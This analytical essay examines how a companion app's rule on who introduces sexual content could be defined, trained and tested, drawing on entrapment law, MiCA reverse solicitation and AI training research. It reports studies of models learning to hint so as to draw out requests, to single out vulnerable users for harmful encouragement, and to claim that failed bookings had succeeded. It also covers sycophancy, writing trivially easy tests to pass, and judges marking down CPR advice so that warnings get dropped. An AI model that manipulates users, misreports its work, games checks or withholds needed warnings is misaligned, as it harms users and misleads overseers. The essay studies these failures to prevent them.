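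Two government agencies spent two and a half years testing whether Jacobson would break a new law against child pornography. They wrote to him through five invented organisations and an invented pen pal. Some of the organisations claimed to defend sexual freedom or oppose censorship, and two sent him surveys about his sexual interests. The pen pal used what an inspector called "mirroring", reflecting whatever interests Jacobson expressed. Jacobson stopped writing to him after two letters, neither of which mentioned child pornography. After 26 months of mailings, the agencies offered Jacobson illegal material and he ordered some. A search of his home found nothing else to suggest that he collected it.

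A jury convicted Jacobson, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The government didn't dispute that it had induced the crime, so it had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed to commit it before its agents first approached him. His earlier order was legal, and the majority thought it showed at most a general inclination. His answers to the agencies' letters couldn't show what he would have done without those letters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *646. Recent Entrapment Cases*, entrapment is generally a question for the jury, but the Court decided this case as a matter of law.

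The outcome depended on whether the judges considered the government's conduct before it offered Jacobson illegal material. He placed an order both times an agency made such an offer, so he looks willing if that earlier conduct is ignored. The majority wrote that the dissent was wrong to treat it as irrelevant.

The same choice arises in the eight-message chat between the companion app and the recently single user. If the AI's offer to flirt in message 6 counts as its first hint, the user's joke about dating a phone in message 5 looks like evidence of an existing interest. If the AI's compliment in message 4 counts as the first hint, the user had written only about a breakup and quiet evenings before it. An AI company could follow the majority's approach and give most weight to what the user wrote before the AI's first hint.

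An AI shouldn't treat quick acceptance the way the U.S. Supreme Court did in Jacobson's case. The Court said that if agents had simply made an offer and Jacobson had promptly taken it, his entrapment defence would probably have failed, because readily committing a crime shows predisposition. That makes sense for crimes, since few people commit one out of politeness, but people often say "sure, ha" just to be polite.

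The opinion also quotes the government's internal guidelines for undercover work, which let agents offer an inducement if they had reason to suspect the particular person, or if they had structured the opportunity so that the people drawn to it were likely to be already inclined to commit the crime. A companion app could meet the second condition by putting explicit roleplay in a separate section that adults have to look for, instead of hinting at it in ordinary chats, so that interested users would mostly identify themselves.

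Entrapment law determines whether the government may punish someone it tempted, not whether the conduct was acceptable. The Court said there could be no dispute about the evils of child pornography. Similarly, proof that an AI drew out a request is a good reason not to blame the user, but it doesn't show whether the AI should have granted the request.

### Reverse solicitation

European financial law offers a closer parallel, because it deals with businesses that profit if the customer seems to have made the first move. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has an exemption that lets a firm based outside the EU serve a client there. PwC Legal quotes the condition that the service must be "initiated at the own exclusive initiative of the client", without any solicitation by the firm. Lawyers call this *reverse solicitation*. The exemption gives firms an obvious motive to advertise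 first and then claim the customer came unprompted.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, has tried to prevent this. In its final report, ESMA (2024) called the exemption "very narrowly framed" and warned firms not to assume it applies or use it to circumvent the law. The guidelines that followed in February 2025 define solicitation broadly and the client's initiative narrowly, according to a summary by RegAlert. Carty, in *ESMA Issues New Rules for Non-EU Crypto Firms Engaging EU Clients*, writes that most marketing, and even educational activity, may count as solicitation if it reaches an EU audience, whatever the firm intended.

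An AI policy could define the AI's initiative just as broadly. Compliments, teasing offers and informative asides about sex would all count if they led towards a sexual request, even if nobody had designed them to. The policy could still allow them, but the company could not cite the resulting request as proof that the user had started it.

Even when a client genuinely approaches a firm, the firm may not use that approach to market further services of the same type outside the context of the original transaction. The guidelines give criteria for deciding when crypto-assets are not of the same type, such as differences in technology or in how easily people can trade them. A companion app would need similar criteria for romance, so that it didn't treat a request for one love scene as a reason to propose another the next week.

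The firm also has to be able to prove that the client alone initiated contact, and Maples Group's *ESMA Reverse Solicitation Guidance MiCA* advises firms to keep detailed records showing this. The record-keeping therefore falls to the party that benefits from the exemption and knows what marketing it did. The equivalent for an AI company would be to keep the developer's hidden instructions and the AI's earlier offers along with the visible chat. Users could also ask the AI why it made an offer, since the October 2026 Spec, as KIberblick describes it, requires full and accurate answers about how the model used context.

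Records are less convincing if the interested party scripted them. One of the government's letters to Jacobson asked him to affirm that he wasn't an undercover officer trying to entrap the fictitious seller. The declaration made the sale look more genuine, but the government had arranged both. A companion app that makes users tick a box saying "I asked for this" would have much the same problem.

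EU supervisors therefore don't have to rely on a firm's own account. RegAlert reports that their methods include geo-targeting analysis, which can help show where a firm aimed its marketing. An AI company could look for a similar pattern across many chats. Suppose it randomly gives half its adult users a version of the app that hints at romance and half a version that doesn't. If 12 per cent of the first group ask for romance and only 3 per cent of the second do, the estimated share of requests in the first group that the hints produced is

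(12 − 3) ÷ 12 = 75 per cent

Nobody could tell from a single transcript which requests those were, and each might look like the user's own idea. The estimate assumes that the hints didn't deter anyone who would otherwise have asked. Some shy users may have been glad of the hint, so the company would still need to find out how many regretted saying yes.

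## What happens when the rule becomes a training signal

To teach a model an initiator rule, a company has to turn the rule into *training signals*, meaning labels, scores or ratings that change a model's behaviour. The model learns what those signals reward, even if the written rule forbids it.

### From a written rule to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has learned to continue text, then trains it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the company rates them and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines many signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular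 with users.

Suppose the rule is that an AI may write a sexual scene for an adult who asks, but may not suggest one. The company might begin training with example conversations. In some, an adult asks for a scene and the AI writes it, and in others, nobody asks for one and the AI keeps to the user's topic.

The company could also use a *grader*, an AI model that reads the rule and a conversation and rates the reply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses to test its models. The grader receives the Model Spec, the whole conversation and a short rubric explaining what compliance means in that case. It scores the reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes only if the median is 6 or 7.

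A *reward model* learns from many comparisons between replies, often made by people, to predict which reply would be preferred. It can then score new replies in bulk, given the conversation so far, without anyone rereading the written rule. If the people making the comparisons overlooked who raised the topic, the model's scores won't take it into account either.

Vague rules produce inconsistent scores. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three leading models judge whether replies from OpenAI's models complied with the Spec. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, and much of the disagreement arose because they interpreted the same principle differently. An initiator rule would probably do no better, since human annotators also disagree about who introduced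 romance into a chat.

### What the grader has to see

In an invented batch of 100 sexually explicit replies, 80 went to adults who had asked and 20 to people who hadn't. The company values a solicited reply at +1 and an unsolicited one at −4. If annotators see only the reply, they have to give both kinds the same label, and the best single value is the average:

(80 × 1 − 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 0

Training on that label doesn't teach the model to write the scene for users who asked for it and leave it out for users who didn't. A harsher label would lead the model to refuse everyone.

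Annotators need to see the whole conversation, because a reply like "sure, ha" looks like a request unless they can also see the AI's offer to flirt. They also need the developer's hidden instructions if the rule treats scripted flirting differently from spontaneous flirting.

### Learning a shortcut

A reward model that receives the whole conversation may still make little use of it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often rely on features such as a reply's length or overly agreeable tone. Its remedy measures how well the user's intent can be reconstructed from the reply, which favours replies that depend on what the user wanted. This raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025)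 describes models that associate a word such as "food" with positive sentiment regardless of context.

A model trained on an initiator rule may learn a similar shortcut and react to a keyword in the user's message. Imagine that the word "sex" appears in 90 per cent of the training chats in which an adult asks for a scene and in 5 per cent of those in which nobody does. If the two kinds are equally common, a model that checks only for the word will be right 92.5 per cent of the time. But it will treat "my doctor asked about my sex life" as an invitation, and perhaps "stop talking about sex" too.

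Example conversations can teach the wrong lesson for the same reason, because several rules may fit them equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a small model on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

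Chats in which an AI flirts only after the user does are just as ambiguous. They fit the rule "wait for an invitation", but also "copy the user's tone" and "flirt with anyone who mentions dating". To separate these rules, a company needs examples in which they lead to different replies, such as a chat in which a user describes a bad date and wants sympathy.

### How training can reward hinting

A reward model can take the whole conversation so far as input and still score only the latest reply. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) notes that most training from human feedback works this way, which makes models passive. The researchers instead scored each reply by what happened later in the conversation, using an AI to play the user. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI's help, their model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent,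 partly because it asked useful questions.

The same kind of credit can teach a model to hint. In an invented two-turn example, the AI can use its first reply either to stay silent about sex or to drop a hint. If the user then asks for a sexual scene, the AI writes it and earns 1 for solicited content. Users ask 5 per cent of the time if the AI has stayed silent and 30 per cent of the time after a hint, and the grader deducts 0.1 for the hint. The expected scores are:

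staying silent: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

hinting: 0.30 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.20

Training therefore favours hinting, although the AI never writes a scene the user hasn't requested. Staying silent is better only when the penalty exceeds 0.25, the amount the hint adds to the chance of a request.

The company could raise the penalty, treat a request the AI elicited as the AI's own initiative so that fulfilling it earns no reward, or stop crediting the first reply with what happens in the second turn.

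| Scoring of the first reply | Staying silent | Hinting |
|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Penalty for hinting raised to 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Elicited requests earn nothing | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| No credit for the later turn | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Increasing the penalty is simple, but the right size depends on the user. If a hint raises a lonely user's chance of asking from 5 to 60 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 0.55. A penalty set for the average user would therefore still reward hinting to the most suggestible users. The penalty also has to double if the grader notices only half the hints. A penalty that large would teach the AI to avoid innocent remarks that a grader might mistake for hints, such as asking how a date went.

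If requests elicited by the AI count as its own initiative, it earns no reward when a hint works, so the company doesn't have to guess how suggestible each user is. The grader still has to recognise the hints. If the AI receives no deduction for a missed hint and the resulting request counts as the user's own, hinting increases the AI's expected reward again once the grader misses more than 37.5 per cent of hints. This remedy can also be unfair to users who would have asked without a hint, since the AI gains nothing by granting their requests.

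If a turn earns no credit for what happens in later turns, the model gains nothing extra by hinting, even when the grader misses the hint. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. When the researchers scored each step separately, the model stopped doing this and wrote better code.

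A method called MONA keeps some foresight by having an overseer judge whether a step is likely to be useful later, without seeing how things turn out. The overseer could approve a question about whether the user is safe at home and reject a teasing offer.

MONA doesn't help when the overseer likes the teasing offer for its own sake, because the model is then rewarded for it immediately. It may also stop a model from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. It still seems well suited to a companion app's hints, because the app would probably lose little of value without flirting strategies that no human reviewer could follow.

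### Training on what users like

In the hinting example, the grader at least tries to apply the rule. When users supply the ratings, they reward whatever pleased them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users wanted support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or an opinion on politics.

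The model had already had safety training and behaved well at first in nearly every setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, and telling others that failed bookings had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from clues about their character and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

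Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the conversations about personal problems, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them. If a company penalised only obvious sexual hints, its model might similarly switch to hints that the grader doesn't detect.

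This evidence is old and comes from a small model and artificial users. It also does not show a model learning to lead users into making requests over a long conversation. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. The more relevant result is that a model can treat a vulnerable minority differently while its average behaviour looks fine. A rule based on who raised the subject would not have helped the users who asked for encouragement to take drugs, since they had raised it themselves.

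In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

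OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks and released it anyway. Ratings could similarly mislead a company about unprompted flirting, because someone who enjoys it may tap the thumbs-up, while someone who finds it creepy may close the app without leaving a rating.

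Later research suggests that user ratings are only part of the explanation for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. After learning from example conversations, the models already had sycophancy scores that were at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

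The earlier stage also used 7 to 43 times as many training examples, including the data with the strongest signs of sycophancy. However, the models were small, and larger models trained on preferences wrote many of the examples, so some of the effect may have come from those larger models.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training against a fixed reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring ones. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can pick up a habit from examples and a badly chosen reward can then strengthen it. A company with an initiator rule therefore has to check its example conversations as carefully as its ratings. If the examples include companions who flirt in their second message, the model may learn to do so before anyone has scored a reply.

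### How well models follow published rules

OpenAI's own tests show that models have become better at following its Spec. Guo and Wolfe report compliance rates of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their 596 prompts cover 225 parts of the Spec, or two to three prompts for each. The prompts are short, everyday conversations, and longer ones are planned but not yet included. The tests are therefore a useful overview but a poor way to find out whether a model gradually steers a user towards sex.

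Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used harder tests, including prompts that pressed the model to break a rule. GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 per cent of the Spec's firm requirements they tested, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Swapping the AI judge hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved one model's overall score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such scores are therefore safer for comparing models than for quoting as failure rates.

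Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the AI companies prohibit. All but one of these came from the companies' specifications, so the study provides the least evidence about some of the most sensitive material.

An average can also hide the cases where a rule is unclear. Zhang and colleagues generated requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, then compared the answers of five OpenAI models. All five models broke the Spec in 0.7 per cent of cases where their answers differed little, and in 9.7 per cent of cases where they differed most. The researchers traced many of the latter cases to principles that were ambiguous or contradicted each other. An initiator rule that doesn't define "topic", "hint" and "level of explicitness" would probably cause the same problem.

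GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow their specifications. None of these studies separates the effect of who introduced a topic from the effect of the topic itself. Separating them requires a test designed for that purpose.

### A test with matched conversations

Testers could write pairs of conversations with the same sensitive content and wording as close as possible, changing only who introduces the topic. In one version the user suggests a love scene and the AI agrees, and in the other their roles are swapped. The testers write both sides of the opening, and the model then writes its next few replies to a simulated user.

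The nearest precedent is a test by Williams and colleagues, who gave their trained model two almost identical user profiles that differed only in character traits. The model gave harmful encouragement to one and sensible advice to the other. The equivalent test here compares two versions of a chat that differ only in who makes the sexual suggestion. A model that has learned an initiator rule should go further when the user makes it. A model that has learned to react to a keyword should respond in much the same way to both versions, and to a control chat in which the user mentions sex only as a medical matter.

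The testers need at least three results, because a model can do well on one by failing another:

| Result | What the testers count |
|---|---|
| Unsolicited rate | Chats without an opening in which the AI introduces or hints at the content |
| Response to requests | Permitted requests from adults that the AI fulfils |
| Escalation | Replies more explicit than anything the user has asked for or written |

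A model that refuses everything will score perfectly on avoiding unsolicited content but terribly on responding to requests. A model that waits to be asked but turns every kiss into a sex scene will score well on both measures but badly on escalation. Graders can judge how explicit each reply is without seeing the rest of the chat, so that their opinions about who introduced the topic don't affect the scores.

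Unsolicited remarks may be rare, so the test has to be large. Suppose a company wants to know whether new training has cut the unsolicited rate from 2 to 1 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, and at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The standard formula gives the number of conversations it needs with each version of the model:

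(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

About 200 conversations with each version would be enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10 per cent. If the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless chats, the company needs about 3,900 conversations with each version instead of 2,300. The conversations also have to be different, since 2,300 light rewordings of the same 20 chats provide much less information than 2,300 distinct chats.

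The test chats also should not resemble the training chats too closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers trained Claude on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of their tests. Claude did better on that test, but not on separate audits of its behaviour. A model trained on hundreds of breakup chats might likewise pass a test made of breakup chats and still flirt with someone who wants help with a cover letter.

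### The risk of losing warnings

A model trained never to raise sensitive topics first may also stop giving warnings. In an invented set of 10,000 chats, the model raises a sensitive topic unprompted 100 times. Ninety of these remarks are unwanted and ten are necessary, such as mentioning a crisis line to a user who has lost a job and asks where to buy a rope. If the grader penalises all 100, the model scores best by making none of them. The rate of unprompted remarks then falls from 1 per cent to zero, which looks like complete success even though the ten necessary remarks are gone too.

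A defender can fairly reply that a narrow initiator rule, as written, doesn't cover warnings, but graders can apply a well-meant rule too literally. *SpecEval* found an example in OpenAI's guidance on preventing imminent harm, which told the model to give only generic safety advice and a disclaimer. AI judges marked down replies that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. Using those judgements as training scores would have taught the model to withhold the instructions.

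The model may also learn the wrong rule on its own, as the cheese experiment suggests. If every example of good behaviour shows the AI waiting for the user to raise a sensitive topic, the examples fit "don't mention anything upsetting" as well as they fit "don't make unwanted advances". The company should therefore include chats in which the AI is right to raise the topic first, and reward it for doing so.

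Explaining the reason for the rule seems to help too. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples of it behaving well, its rate of misconduct in their tests fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Li and colleagues found that models trained on rules without reasons sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. In one model, adding reasons cut the rate of such reinterpretation from 20 to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12 per cent. Both studies tested AI agents in scenarios designed to elicit acts such as blackmail, so the benefit may be smaller in conversations about sex or suicide.

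None of these experiments trained a model on an initiator rule, so nobody knows how many more warnings a model would miss after such training. The matched-conversation test can measure this if it includes chats like the one about the rope. The company should then report missed warnings next to the unsolicited rate, and treat a rise in missed warnings as a failure even if the unsolicited rate has fallen to zero.
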